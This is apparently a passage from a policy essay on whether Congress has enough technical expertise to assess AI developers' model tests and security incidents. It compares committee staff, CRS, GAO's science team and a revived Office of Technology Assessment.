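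Committee staff often cover several subjects, and few have attacked a model. Fellowships bring some scientists and engineers to Congress, usually for about a year. Smalley reports that the House's new AI safety caucus plans to have developers, independent experts and government officials brief members after security incidents. That should help, but caucuses have no budget for their own staff. If Congress hears about a developer's test mainly from that developer, it is again relying on the company's word.

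The Congressional Research Service can explain law and policy quickly. It published its analysis of *Slaughter* three days after the decision. But it doesn't test models, and its analysts would need outside help to judge whether a jailbreak was serious.

Since 2019, GAO has had a dedicated science and technology team whose scientists and engineers write assessments for Congress. The team is probably the best place to add a few people who can read test logs, check the statistics and question a company's engineers. These staff would need clearances for the classified annexes and would have to answer committees within days, much faster than GAO completes an ordinary study.

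Some members and outside groups want to revive the Office of Technology Assessment, which studied technical questions for Congress until lawmakers stopped funding it in 1995. Congress never repealed the law that created it, so an appropriation could bring it back. The office worked under a board with equal numbers from each party, which helped both sides trust its reports. But those reports often took a year or more, and a company may replace a model in that time. A revived office would be good for questions that don't need quick answers, such as which kinds of test predict real harm. It would also partly duplicate GAO's team, which is cheaper to expand.

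Congress may be losing expertise. An August coalition letter from America Labs (2026) described the House Appropriations Committee's investigative staff as apparently being wound down. The committee helps decide the Center's budget, and would then have fewer people to investigate how the Center spent it.
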